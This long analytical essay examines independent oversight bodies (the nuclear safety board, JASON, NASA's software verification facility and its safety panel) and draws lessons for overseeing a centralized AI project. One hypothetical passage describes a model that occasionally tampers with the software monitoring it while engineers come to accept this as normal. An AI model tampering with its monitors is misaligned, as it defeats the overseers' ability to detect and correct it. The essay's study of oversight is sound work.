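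The department's doubt about jurisdiction had some basis, because the testers touch the weapons and weapon safety is outside the board's functions. But the testers are also plant equipment that protects plant workers, which Congress created the board to review. The agency did not have to win this argument, or even make it, as long as it kept considering the question.

The board's staff did not get far enough to find out whether the testers are faulty, though nothing in its letters suggests that they are. GAO describes the board as the only federal agency that provides independent oversight of these plants, and Pantex has no competitor whose engineers might notice a problem. A single AI project that shut out its overseer would be in the same position.

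### Project Velocity

The dispute over drafts mattered more than usual in 2026 because the department was rewriting its safety rules. The board had asked for a list of regulations that might expire, proposed changes to the rule that protects workers from radiation, and a memorandum from the Secretary on dropping the principle that radiation doses should be kept as low as reasonably achievable. It received none of them. In May the department added expiry provisions to several regulations, which made the request for the list pointless.

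The board could once influence such changes. In December 2023 it questioned a proposed revision to the order on restarting nuclear plants that would let a plant reopen without a readiness review after being shut for up to 18 months. Officials briefed the board in June 2024 and worked with it on its concerns before issuing the final order that September.

On August 13, 2026, the department announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of the orders and other directives governing its laboratories and weapons plants and canceled four more. The department described this as a modernization that would hold contractors accountable for results instead of for following procedures. A month earlier, Lee had told Congress that the board could not see many of the safety directives then being revised.

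Members of Congress objected in a November 20 letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published. They feared the changes would weaken safety protections and end standard reporting of accidents and injuries, and asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate. They asked, among other things, whether the department had formally consulted any independent overseers before approving the changes.

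## JASON and its sponsors

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has statutory rights and a full-time staff, yet the Department of Energy still shut it out of much of the department's work. JASON has no comparable rights or staff, but most of its members are professors with secure jobs, so an agency that dislikes a report can do little to harm their careers. The agency can stop buying reports, though, and in 2019 the Pentagon almost closed JASON that way.

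JASON has often given its sponsors answers they did not want, so their funding does not seem to have determined its conclusions. Sponsors have had much more control over which questions the group studies, what data it sees and who reads its reports.

### How the group works

JASON began in 1960, when a few physicists won Pentagon money to spend a summer learning about defense problems. "They just formed themselves," Ann Finkbeiner, who wrote a history of the group, told National Public Radio in a story carried by WAMC. Members have picked their own successors ever since, and many of the newer ones are not physicists. *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, put the membership at about 40 in 2019 and the output at 12 to 15 reports a year. A 2026 Pentagon notice lists about 70 members.

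Nearly all of JASON's members are anonymous. In 2019 only the chair, Russell Hemley, and the vice-chair, Ellen Williams, publicly acknowledged being members. Members who take no public credit have little to gain professionally from pleasing a sponsor. But anonymity makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a member has a financial interest in the subject of a study.

Members hold security clearances and meet at least four times a year. Agencies brief them on problems, and the members do most of the research and writing together over the summer. A contractor books the travel, runs the secure rooms and handles the money.

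The government has changed how it pays for JASON's work. Seymour Deitchman worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, the research center that supported JASON in the 1960s. In *An Insider's Account*, he writes that the Pentagon's research agency set aside a block of money each year, and members chose their own topics after hearing the briefings. They had to tell the Pentagon what they planned to study, but Deitchman never knew it to turn a topic down. Agencies now buy studies one at a time. Members can still propose a subject, but someone in the government has to be willing to pay for it.

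### Nuclear weapons in Vietnam

The older arrangement made JASON's best-known act of dissent possible. At a party in the spring of 1966, a senior officer with access to President Johnson said it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time" in Vietnam. The physicist Freeman Dyson writes in *What is JASON?* (2003) that he and other members could not tell whether the officer was joking and decided to do a study in case he was serious. Deitchman thought Defense Secretary Robert McNamara might also have encouraged the study.

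Four JASON members spent a combined three months on *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967), which left out ethics and assessed whether the weapons would help the United States win battles. Nuclear weapons would certainly destroy bridges and airfields, but enemy troops moved in small groups under forest cover. In one US Army exercise, a search plane flew eight sorties over military targets without spotting any. Explosions could block supply trails by knocking down trees, but the enemy could reopen most of the routes in about a month, and "a tree can only be blown down once". A nuclear version of the existing bombing campaign against North Vietnam's supply lines would use about 3,000 weapons a year.

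American forces were much better targets. They were packed into 14 large bases, and about 100 small nuclear weapons supplied by the Soviet Union could have destroyed their ability to fight.

Dyson and colleagues also found a mistake in earlier war games. Analysts at the RAND Corporation and the Research Analysis Corporation had made nuclear weapons look useful by committing large forces to intense battles within a few days. In a longer war, the enemy would have retreated into the forest and the fighting would have ended in stalemate. To find this mistake, the four members needed good judgment and access to the war games, but they did not have to build anything. An AI overseer could find the same kind of error by checking whether a test resembles the conditions in which people will use the model.

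They were independent of the Pentagon but not neutral. One of them, the physicist Steven Weinberg, later wrote for the Nautilus Institute that the analysis was honest but reached much the conclusions the group had expected. Weinberg would not have helped write the report if he had not expected them. The group left out its moral objections because they would have made the analysis look biased. This does not make the arithmetic wrong, but a panel that chooses its own members and questions could easily overlook evidence against a view all its members share.

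It is hard to show that anyone heeded the report. Deitchman returned to the Pentagon in the fall of 1966, heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons, and inferred that the study had worked. POGO repeats his inference as evidence of the group's value. But Dyson remembered no official reaction at all, and Weinberg never learned whether the report had any effect. Harold Brown, who had been the Pentagon's research chief, did not recall hearing about it. The idea also came back in February 1968, when American Marines were under siege at Khe Sanh and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked the Pacific commander to look at nuclear options. The government had several good reasons besides the report not to use nuclear weapons.

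### The electronic barrier

In the summer of 1966, members also studied whether the bombing of North Vietnam was achieving anything and whether the United States could stop men and supplies from reaching the South in some other way. They hoped an alternative would reduce the pressure to bomb.

Deitchman and five members sketched a solution in one afternoon at a girls' school in Massachusetts. Aircraft would drop sensors along the supply routes, and other aircraft would use the signals to find where to attack. The full group worked out the details that summer and produced the first thorough description of the trail network through Laos.

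The Pentagon's leaders reacted very differently to the two parts of this work. Members had reported that the figures for enemy casualties and infiltration were too unreliable to show whether the bombing strategy was succeeding. John McNaughton, one of McNamara's main advisers on the war, complained that they had failed to prove that it was. The lack of evidence did not lead him to reconsider the strategy. McNamara, who was frustrated with the bombing, had read the report before the briefing and marked pages to ask about. Most of the questions were about the barrier. He decided to build it, even though its designers gave it about a one in twenty chance of success.

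The Pentagon quickly adopted an invention whose designers expected it to fail, while one of the Pentagon's most influential officials dismissed a sound criticism. Managers often find it easier to accept a proposal to build something new than a reason to doubt what they are already doing.

Deitchman credited the sensors with helping to end the siege of Khe Sanh by showing American gunners where to fire. But North Vietnam kept supplying its forces in the South, and the Air Force used the sensors to direct years of heavy bombing in Laos, although the designers had hoped for less bombing. JASON was also no longer well placed to judge the barrier, because its members had invented it, and Deitchman's favorable verdict has the same weakness. Overseers can be co-opted by helping a program in this way. In AI they would be very tempted to help, because a project's managers would want them to suggest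 safeguards as well as criticize the existing ones.

### Testing and plutonium

JASON's work on nuclear testing was more clearly connected to a decision. In 1995 the Clinton administration was negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and officials disagreed about whether it should allow very small ones. The Department of Energy asked JASON what the country would lose by giving them up. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, led the study, which JASON members wrote with veteran designers from the weapons laboratories.

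JASON's *Nuclear Testing* (1995) concluded that the United States could have high confidence in its existing weapons without test explosions, as long as it watched closely for signs of aging and kept the skills to fix any problems. The smallest tests would teach the designers little. Tests with yields of around 500 tons, which some officials wanted to keep, would be more informative, but the panel did not consider them essential.

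Clinton endorsed a complete ban that August, within days of the study's release. Defense News, drawing on Finkbeiner's history, lists the push to sign the treaty among the group's major roles. But Clinton was already sympathetic to a ban, and the heads of the weapons laboratories had also given assurances, provided the government paid for a large program to maintain the weapons without testing. The study probably made the decision easier to defend rather than changing Clinton's mind. The United States signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it three years later.

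JASON's plutonium studies are a better test of whether it tells its sponsor what the sponsor wants to hear. Nobody knew how long a pit, the plutonium core of a warhead, would last, because radioactive decay slowly damages the plutonium. The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories had each estimated pit lifetimes, and the National Nuclear Security Administration had JASON review their work.

The 2006 JASON review, which the agency paid for, found that most types of pit would last at least 100 years. The agency was planning a factory able to make about 125 pits a year, and the finding weakened one of its main arguments for the factory, that existing pits were aging. The agency dropped the plan in 2008. The factory's cost and the shrinking arsenal were also reasons to drop it.

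The 2019 follow-up was friendlier to the agency's plans. Congress had by then ordered the agency to reach a production rate of 80 pits a year. In a short public letter, JASON criticized the weapons program for neglecting research on aging over the previous decade. It also urged the agency to restart pit production as quickly as possible, in case aging turned out to be a problem. Both pieces of advice are reasonable if one doesn't know how the pits are aging. But according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*, the agency had rescued JASON from closure that same year, and the full study was classified. There is no sign that gratitude affected the advice, but outsiders cannot check.

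JASON studied the subject again and found, in a study completed in March 2026, that the plutonium pits were aging slowly. This is closer to its 2006 finding and makes it harder to argue that the group had drifted permanently toward its sponsor's view.

### Who acts on the advice

The people who acted on JASON's criticism were often outside the program it had criticized. In 2007 the group reviewed the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design that the weapons agency hoped to certify without a test explosion. It found that the certification plan needed more experiments and analysis, partly because new manufacturing methods might introduce new faults. Congress, which already had doubts about the program, removed its funding that December. A 2009 study found that the agency could keep existing warheads working for decades by continuing to refurbish them.

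Peter Zimmerman, a former State Department arms-control official, described an even cheaper success. According to POGO, he paid JASON $20,000 to examine a proposed hafnium bomb, which its supporters thought could fit the power of a small nuclear weapon into a hand grenade. JASON's members found fatal flaws in the physics, and Congress later ended the program. Zimmerman estimated that this had saved tens of millions of dollars. He wanted to know whether the idea worked and, unlike its supporters, had no reason to hope for a particular answer.

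Congress has also requested JASON reviews. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the defense act for fiscal 2020 called for JASON to assess the Pentagon's electronic warfare programs and options for replacing the W78 warhead. If the government ran a single AI project, Congress might be the only body with both an interest in commissioning such a review and the power to act on it.

Congress would also need to see the report, which a sponsor may not allow. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, refused to release an unclassified 2016 JASON study called "Counterspace". The agency said the study was deliberative material and contained information covered by arms export rules, FAS reported. The 1967 report on nuclear weapons in Vietnam stayed secret until 2002. Its title leaked early, but because the contents were secret, Weinberg could not tell critics that the report argued against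 using the weapons.

JASON has also studied AI, with mixed results. Its 2017 report for the Pentagon, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*, warned that neural networks were hard to verify, debug and protect from attack, which is still true. But the report also treated artificial general intelligence as a small field that was not advancing quickly, and it dismissed fears that AI could threaten human existence. Progress since then has been much faster than the report implied. Many computer scientists shared the report's view at the time, so the mistake isn't evidence that the Pentagon influenced JASON's members, but it does show that a panel with no stake in the answer can still adopt the prevailing opinion of the experts it consults.

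An AI panel modeled on JASON would struggle to match its independence. A university physicist can usually judge a warhead study without hoping for a job at Los Alamos. Many academic AI researchers consult for the leading companies or depend on them for computing power, and would probably depend on the merged project in the same way. The panel would also need permanent access to the project's tests. JASON sees what a sponsor shows it for a particular study, and a panel that spent a summer on one question would miss most of the changes to a rapidly developing AI system.

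Some people who have worked in government doubt that JASON has much influence even on its usual subjects. A former intelligence official told Defense News that they had come across only one JASON study in more than ten years of intelligence work, and that its findings "didn't really represent reality". Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, wanted to know who had ordered the studies and whether policymakers had found them useful. One disappointing study is weak evidence about the quality of the rest, but if an intelligence official rarely encounters JASON's work, its excellent reputation among outside scientists is a poor guide to its influence.

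### The disputes of 2002 and 2019

DARPA oversaw JASON until 2002, when the agency tried to appoint three new members to the group. JASON refused, and DARPA's director, Tony Tether, ended its sponsorship, according to Gizmodo. After a public quarrel, the Pentagon moved JASON to the office of its research and engineering chief, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation took over running the group. JASON kept the right to choose its own members only because another part of the Pentagon was willing to fund it.

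Seventeen years later, that office tried to end the arrangement. On March 28, 2019, three days before JASON's five-year contract expired, the Pentagon canceled the competition for a new one. Hilton (2019), a contracting officer, told MITRE in *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011* that the office now needed one study instead of several, so a new open-ended contract did not make economic sense. Hilton offered a single study of electronic warfare.

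The group cost about $7 million a year, a tiny sum for the Pentagon. Other agencies also ordered studies through the open-ended contract, so canceling it would have cut off sponsors that still wanted them. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists speculated that JASON's disagreements with government policy had played a part in the decision. Hemley, who had received no warning, declined to blame politics, and no known document shows a political motive. The office may simply have had little use for the group and not cared that other agencies did.

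The National Nuclear Security Administration had JASON studies under way, so on April 25 it offered JASON a temporary contract to run for eight months from June 1, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). Defense Daily put the contract's value at $5 million. On May 3 a bipartisan group of senators and representatives urged the Pentagon to find JASON a permanent home. That December, Congress directed the Pentagon to restore an arrangement like the old one, but with a different office, acquisition and sustainment, in charge.

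The Pentagon took more than a year to comply, and the nuclear agency extended its own contract in the meantime. In February 2021 MITRE, the only bidder, won a new five-year contract worth up to $47 million. JASON survived because it had several customers and supporters in Congress. An overseer of a single AI project could not count on a second agency to fund it if the project's leaders stopped paying.

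By March 2026 agencies had used almost all the money available under the 2021 contract, and the Pentagon raised the limit, according to GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026). On May 21 the Pentagon began looking for an organization to run the group's meetings, security and finances under a new contract. It restricted the search to university-affiliated and federally funded research centers because of "the need for unbiased research", according to the notice reproduced in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*.

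No new award had become public by early December 2026. The period for ordering studies under the old contract was due to end on August 27, after one extension. But MITRE can continue supporting the group until February 28, 2027, under a one-year order worth up to $7 million that the Pentagon had already placed through that contract, according to HigherGov (2026).

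## NASA's software verification facility

The engineers at NASA's Independent Verification and Validation facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, examine the product much more closely than JASON or NASA's safety panel does. They study a mission's requirements, designs, code and test results while its developers are still working on them. They and the contractors who checked the space shuttle's software before them have found many faults that the developers missed, including some that could have killed a crew. But NASA has often limited what they could examine, and a project can accept a fault they report instead of fixing it.

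### Verification and validation

Software fails verification when it departs from its specification, and validation when the specification itself is wrong.

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because verification failed to catch a unit error. A ground program reported the thrusters' effect in pound-force seconds. The specification called for newton-seconds, the metric unit, according to NASA's *Deficiencies in Mission Critical Software Development for Mars Climate Orbiter* (2000). The error skewed the navigators' calculations, and the orbiter approached Mars about 170 kilometers too low, where the atmosphere probably destroyed it. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) lists weak verification and validation among the underlying causes.

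The shuttle Endeavour had a validation problem in May 1992, when the routine that calculated its rendezvous firings failed to produce an answer as the crew tried to reach and repair an Intelsat satellite. The routine compared the shuttle's position and speed with limits that the computer stored less precisely. IBM had written it as the requirements specified, and it had passed every preflight test. The crew nearly had to give up before controllers got around the problem by sending up a suitable value from the ground.

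A checker can catch code that doesn't match a document by comparing the two, but has to understand the mission well enough to see when the document itself is wrong.

### How the checkers reviewed a shuttle release

In 1988 a National Research Council committee found that IBM, which wrote the shuttle's main flight software, was also doing most of the supposedly independent checking. That May, NASA gave the independent checking to another company, Intermetrics. The Fairmont facility opened later and took over management of the shuttle work only in 1997, so the best evidence about the method comes largely from a contractor that the shuttle program employed.

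*Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) describes how a new release of the shuttle's software went through the process. A release could take up to 28 months to build and changed about 6 percent of the core code on average.

The checkers first decided what to examine and how closely. They lacked the resources to review everything, so they concentrated on the software for the most dangerous parts of a flight, such as launch and landing. They covered 15 functions in 1988 and only six from 1992 on. They used a scoring tool to assess how critical each component was and how risky the proposed change would be. In the lightest reviews, they studied the change, its requirements and its effects on the rest of the system. In more thorough reviews, they also examined the code, the developer's tests and the possible hazards.

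The shuttle's checkers began with the requirements, comparing each proposed change with problems they had recorded on earlier releases. At the design stage, NASA's checkers ask whether the design meets the requirements and how it might fail in use, according to Hunt's *An approach to Return on Investment (ROI) for Independent Verification and Validation* (2012). The shuttle's checkers later analyzed the finished code and looked for conditions that the developer's tests had left out, but they seldom ran their own tests.

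When something looked wrong, a checker filed an issue, rated its severity from 1 to 5 and discussed it with the developer. Sometimes an explanation was enough to close it. A dangerous fault became a discrepancy report for the developer to fix. A less serious fault became a request for a later release, which the shuttle program's software control board could accept, reject or postpone. The program could also grant a waiver to fly with a known fault. Before each launch, the checkers had to sign a statement on whether the software was ready to fly.

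Minor repairs were often put off for years because any change to working code might introduce a new error. The more serious issues that the checkers had closed by mid-1999 had stayed open for an average of 284 days, and the longest for more than eight years.

### What the checkers found

By July 1992, the checkers had written or prompted 37 discrepancy reports, according to the National Research Council's *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992). Twelve described errors that could have destroyed the shuttle or killed its crew, and the developers' own checks had missed several of these. Four of the 12 involved how IBM's main software worked with Rockwell's backup software. One of these could have shut down all the main engines. The other three could have caused the loss of the shuttle and crew if the crew had needed the backup software while aborting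 a launch.

Each developer had concentrated on its own product, but Intermetrics could study both. Rival AI labs can't do this because they don't normally see each other's code.

Zelkowitz and Rus, whose study the Fairmont facility partly funded, counted 777 issues that the checkers raised between 1988 and mid-1999.

| Severity | What the problem could cause | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of control, an explosion or another hazard | 18 |
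| 2 | Failure to achieve the mission's objectives | 7 |
| 3 | Trouble the crew would notice, or a graver fault in very unlikely conditions | 139 |
| 4 | A trivial departure from the requirements, or an error in the paperwork | 380 |
| 5 | Poor programming style or difficulty with maintenance | 233 |

Nearly four-fifths of the issues were in the bottom two categories. Of the 164 in the top three, 84 led to no change in the software, often because the developer had done the work correctly but described it badly. The other 80 led to a correction or a plan for one. The checkers found 47 of these 80 (59 percent) before the developer released the software to NASA. Five of the 33 they found later had the highest severity and could have reached a mission.

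The developers still found most of the faults. IBM estimated that its own checks caught about 98 percent of errors before release. Across ten releases, the main software's developer recorded 886 defects before release and 209 afterward, while the checkers raised 24 issues of the top three severities before release and 27 afterward. The figures are not strictly comparable, since some of the checkers' issues were not defects. But they suggest that the checkers contributed proportionately more to finding faults that the developer's first round of checks had missed.

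Zelkowitz and Rus also compared the periods before and after 1988. Ten errors of the highest severity had flown on shuttle missions, nine of them in software from before the independent checking began. The tenth was in code that never ran. This is encouraging, but they had no similar software without independent checkers for comparison. IBM was improving its own reviews during the same years, and many of the old errors had already been found.

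Few studies have a comparison group, and their results disagree. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process*, a report by Arthur, Groener and colleagues (1998), describes an experiment in which NASA's Langley Research Center paid two groups to develop software, and only one group had independent checkers. Zelkowitz and Rus call its results similar to their own. But *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* reports that NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory found no benefit when it added independent checking to two medium-sized projects and compared them with two similar past ones. Neither study is large enough to settle whether independent checking helps. The individual faults on the shuttle are better evidence, because the developers had a fair chance to find them first.

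NASA did not always fix the faults that the checkers found. They discovered seven errors of the highest severity in the software for aborting a mission, and the shuttle program waived six of them. Some of these waivers may have been sensible, since an error might matter only if several unlikely failures happened together. But the booster joint that destroyed Challenger had also flown under a waiver.

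### Estimates of the return on investment

In 2006 the Fairmont facility reported that it had saved NASA $1.6 billion that year by spending $19 million, a return of 83 to 1. The essay *Rocket science and big money*, on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs how it got this number. The facility assumed that a fault becomes much more expensive to fix as a project advances. It weighted each issue by how many times more the repair would cost during a mission than at the stage when the checkers found it. For an issue in the requirements, the weight was 200. The facility then added up the weights and divided by the number of issues:

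186,505 ÷ 2,239 ≈ 83

This figure is only the average weight. It would have been the same if the checkers had found half as many issues of each kind for the same money, so it cannot measure a return on spending. The calculation also assumes that nobody else would have caught any of the faults before the mission. By the essay's estimate, the same method would have given a ratio below 3 to 1 if the project's own engineers had caught each fault at the next stage.

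Other estimates are much lower. Zelkowitz and Rus cite an earlier study that found returns of 1.3 to 1.8 on similar NASA software. Hunt, a consultant, reports that a 2008 NASA study found values from 1.5 to 12 and could not identify an agreed method. Hunt notes that most such studies assume the faults would otherwise have survived until the software was in use.

The National Research Council made a simpler argument. Intermetrics' work cost $3.2 million a year, and a replacement shuttle cost about $2 billion. The work would therefore have paid for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of losing a shuttle by about one in 600, even without counting the crew's lives. Nobody can directly measure so small a change in risk, but 12 potentially catastrophic errors in four years make a reduction of that size plausible.

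### Control over what they examined

The shuttle's managers agreed that the independent checking was valuable but planned to stop paying for it by October 1992, because they thought their development process had matured enough to do without it. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center proposed to take over part of the work by confirming that contractors had followed their procedures, without evaluating the software itself. The National Research Council objected that this plan stressed "form over content and process over product". NASA took the council's advice and made the independent checking permanent.

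The National Research Council's final report, *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), judged that the checkers had good technical independence but little managerial or financial independence. They had their own people and tools, but the shuttle program office supplied their budget and its control board decided which functions they could investigate.

The Endeavour error shows what this could lead to. After an earlier report of trouble with numerical precision, the control board asked Intermetrics to look for similar cases. Intermetrics built a tool that found more than 3,400 places in the main software where the code mixed levels of precision. To save money, the program office then restricted the detailed analysis to functions it considered critical to safety, which did not include the rendezvous routine. The National Research Council concluded that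 Intermetrics might well have found the error before the flight if it had been free to continue.

Zelkowitz and Rus later credited the shuttle's checkers with all three kinds of independence, but they used a weaker test of financial independence. They asked only whether the checkers' budget was separate from the developer's. Both budgets still came from the shuttle program.

Fairmont now has a central budget and reports to NASA's safety chief, which removes much of the problem. But the NASA Office of Inspector General's 2003 audit, *Independent Verification and Validation of Software*, found that NASA had not given the facility a complete list of its software projects, so it did not know everything there was to check. A decade later the main problem was money. NASA's chief engineer picked the projects where a software failure was most likely and would do the most harm, and a board that included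 representatives of the mission directorates recommended which to fund. For fiscal 2014 they chose 17 projects but could pay for only 13, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014). Without extra money from Congress, they could have paid for only nine.

In 2009, NASA identified the software for TDRS-K, a communications satellite, as a candidate for review but lacked the funds to review it. The project's managers arranged some extra testing. After launch, noise from a gyroscope interfered with getting the satellite into its proper orbit, and controllers had to send up a software change. The inspector general did not claim that Fairmont would have caught the fault, but the facility had listed reaching orbit as a high-risk function. TDRS-L, the next satellite in the series, was among the four projects without funding in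 2014.

NASA's safety panel recommended in January 2013 that any project going without a review need a formal waiver with the reason on record. NASA changed its rules, but the inspector general thought the change addressed only part of the panel's concern. In 2014 NASA agreed to require projects to document the risk. The audit also found that NASA had spent $82.8 million over 20 years running a building in Fairmont that it did not own and had no legal duty to maintain. Cutting these costs could have freed up to $9.7 million over four years for reviews.

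It is unclear whether Fairmont reviewed the software that led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, or the software involved in two other failures. Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in December 1999 because its software mistook a jolt from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut off the engines too soon. In December 2019, on a test flight without a crew, Boeing's Starliner took the wrong time from its rocket and never reached the space station. Without knowing what Fairmont reviewed, we cannot tell whether its engineers missed these faults or never had a chance to find them.

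### The proposed cut and the new civil servants

Beard reported that the White House proposed cutting Fairmont's budget from $43.3 million to $13.8 million for fiscal 2026, which would have left $9.9 million for work on future Moon and Mars programs and only $1.2 million from NASA's science budget. *NASA responds to questions about budget cut for Fairmont IV&V facility* reports that when Beard asked how the cut would affect staff and services, NASA referred to a general statement about leaner budgets.

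Congress provided $3.0 billion in January 2026 for the NASA account that supplies most of Fairmont's money, according to the Congressional Research Service. The White House had requested $2.1 billion. The Service's tables do not list Fairmont's share. House Science Committee Democrats found that NASA had begun carrying out the President's request in 2025, before Congress voted. Some programs lost staff and contracts to cuts that Congress then rejected, but the effect on Fairmont is unclear. For fiscal 2027 the White House requested $2.0 billion for the same account.

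The Fairmont facility exists because a 1991 law directed NASA to give West Virginia University $10 million for it, and the state's politicians have defended it since. According to the Office of Senator Shelley Moore Capito (2026), the senator opposed the 2026 cut and toured the building that March with NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman, who praised the facility's work. An oversight body without home-state politicians to defend it would be easier to cut.

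In August 2026 NASA announced that it had hired 51 civil servants at Fairmont, according to NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is* (2026). At least some of them already worked at the facility as contractors, so the staff may have grown by much less. One was Fletcher Newell, a systems engineer who had found more than 70 issues in Gateway (a planned lunar space station) and a spacecraft called Space Reactor-1 Freedom. NASA named Newell the facility's engineer of the year in 2025, less than a year after Newell joined. The award suggests that Fairmont still values finding faults in the product itself.

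### Applying the method to a trained AI model

Much of an AI project is ordinary software, including the programs that prepare the data, run the training and monitor the finished model. Fairmont's method would work on this software almost unchanged. A reviewer could trace each requirement to the code and might catch the AI equivalent of a units error, such as a program that rewards the wrong answers during training.

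A reviewer cannot verify the trained model itself by going through it line by line. The model contains a vast number of numerical settings, called weights, which training adjusts automatically, and no particular weight corresponds to a requirement such as "do not help anyone build a weapon". The reviewer has to test the model's behavior instead, and somebody must first write down what the model should do, precisely enough that it can fail the test.

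The overseer would then need its own tests, kept secret from the developers so that they could not train the model to pass them. It would also need enough computing power to run the model many times, whereas the shuttle's checkers could do most of their work by reading. Even a large set of tests gives limited assurance. If a model passes all of 3,000 independent tests, one can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than 0.1 percent of the time. At that rate, a model answering a million requests a day could still fail 1,000 times. The estimate holds only if the tests are a fair sample of what people will ask.

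About 94 percent of the shuttle's core code stayed the same from one release to the next, so the checkers' old findings remained useful. IBM estimated that a new employee needed at least two years to understand the software properly. The overseer of an AI model would have to repeat its tests after each round of further training, because that training can alter every weight in the model. Its staff would also need to learn about new models much faster than the shuttle's checkers learned the flight software.

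Fairmont has begun to work on AI. Newell researched the safety of spacecraft that could learn on their own as an intern, later helped assess a camera-based system for guiding a landing, and now also helps guide NASA's adoption of AI. A landing system is relatively easy to validate because engineers can compare its estimate of the spacecraft's position with the true one. Most requests to a general-purpose model have no single right answer, so its overseer would have to judge both whether the developers had aimed for the right behavior and whether they had achieved it.

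## How overseers come to share a program's assumptions

NASA's software checkers look for faults that the developers have missed. But many people at NASA already knew about the faults behind the two shuttle accidents and had decided that the shuttle could tolerate them. An oversight body can correct this kind of mistake only if its members still judge the problem by a standard from outside the program.

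NASA's safety panel seems to have adopted some of the shuttle program's assumptions in the 1990s, probably because it learned about the program mainly from the program's managers. There is less evidence that reviewers become lenient because they once worked in the industry.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan published a book on the Challenger launch decision in 1996 and later joined the staff of the Columbia investigation. In *System Effects*, she describes how NASA slid toward both accidents through a series of decisions that seemed reasonable to the people making them.

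The process begins when a part does something its design does not allow. On the second shuttle flight, for example, hot gas eroded a rubber O-ring in a booster joint. Engineers study the damage and calculate that the part could survive more of it, which gives them a safety margin. The shuttle's next safe return seems to prove them right. From then on the damage counts as normal, and engineers compare the next incident with their record of past damage instead of with the original design. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared that record to "an elastic waistband". Accepting a slightly worse case then takes little further justification.

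The order of events also misled them, as Vaughan explained in a chapter of *NASA Cultures*, part of a NASA history volume. After a flight with serious damage, the next would have little or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. They blamed the worst cases on freak conditions. When damage became frequent, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. In January 1985, after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, gas eroded one O-ring and reached its backup. Engineers thought such cold was unlikely to return to Florida, and they put off collecting data on how it affected the rings. A year later, some of them wanted to delay Challenger's launch because of the cold but had no data to prove their case.

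NASA needed even less explanation to accept foam damage. It had budgeted for replacing damaged tiles before the shuttle first flew, so it treated the foam damage of 1981 as a repair job. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no series of memos raising concerns about foam like those booster engineers had written about the O-rings. When a large piece of foam came off in October 2002, managers gave the problem a lower status than they had given earlier losses from the same part of the tank.

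*The Cog in the Machine*, a review article on Vaughan's book, argues that the book's own evidence shows something worse than everyday bureaucratic routine. It quotes Vaughan's description of "mission adventurism" at NASA and a disregard for outside reviews, including the safety panel's warning that the shuttle was not an operational system. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan objects to relying on punishment to control organizations because this assumes that people weigh the consequences of misconduct and ignores how their preferences form.

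Each account fits part of the record. The panel had told NASA's leaders plainly that they were trying to fly too often, but they kept trying to. The engineers who cleared the O-rings for flight, however, seem to have believed their own analysis. An overseer with the power to punish might have restrained the leaders, but it would have had little effect on engineers who did not think they were breaking a rule. The accident board's support for Vaughan's theory is weak evidence for it, because she wrote most of the chapter in which the board set it out.

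Something similar could easily happen in an AI project. Suppose its rules forbid models from tampering with the software that monitors them. In testing, a model tampers with it once in 10,000 tasks, and engineers find each case harmless. They let the staff use the model, and nothing bad happens. A year later, reviewers ask only whether the new model tampers more often than the old one.

### Structural secrecy

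NASA had several layers of review that could have stopped this slide. Vaughan blames their failure on structural secrecy, the way an organization's structure can keep people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious a problem is. She does not think the reviews failed because somebody hid the bad news, since people throughout the agency knew about the O-rings and the foam.

Before each launch, NASA held a four-level readiness review that was open to everyone and meant to be adversarial. But reviewers at each level relied on engineering analysis from the level below. Presentations also had to get shorter at each higher level, so senior managers heard the conclusion and few of the doubts. NASA's safety offices could not run their own tests, which might have contradicted the engineers.

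The outside safety panel was independent, but Vaughan thinks its infrequent inspections handicapped it. NASA's engineers also told safety staff about a problem only if they themselves considered it serious. So the people who had already accepted the foam decided whether anyone else would hear about it.

Overseers will find structural secrecy harder to deal with than ordinary concealment. A reviewer with a legal right to documents may find an incriminating memo if managers are hiding a problem. But if the engineers sincerely believe the problem is minor, they will write that in their documents, and the reviewer will have to repeat the analysis or run a new test, which takes much more skill and money than reading.

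In its first briefings to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA described a cautious organization in which any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble. The board later concluded that this description "did not reflect reality". It had seven months, a destroyed shuttle to explain, and good reason to distrust what it heard, advantages that a standing panel on a routine visit lacks.

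### The safety panel's review of 1996

In May 1996 the White House asked NASA to have its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel review the changes to the shuttle program. NASA was cutting its staff from about 25,500 to 17,500 and handing most shuttle operations to United Space Alliance. In its *Review of Issues Associated with Safe Operation and Management* (1996), sent to NASA's Administrator on November 21, the panel concluded that streamlining had "not inadvertently created unacceptable flight or ground risks".

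Those were nearly NASA's own words. In its instructions, the agency had praised the "tremendous progress" of its reorganization and asked the panel to make sure the changes did not "inadvertently create unacceptable risk". NASA also gave the panel a contact from the shuttle program, who would arrange the schedule and content of its briefings, identify people for it to talk to, and help answer its questions. In August, partway through the review, the panel got a new executive director, Norman Starkey, who had been managing the shuttle office at NASA headquarters.

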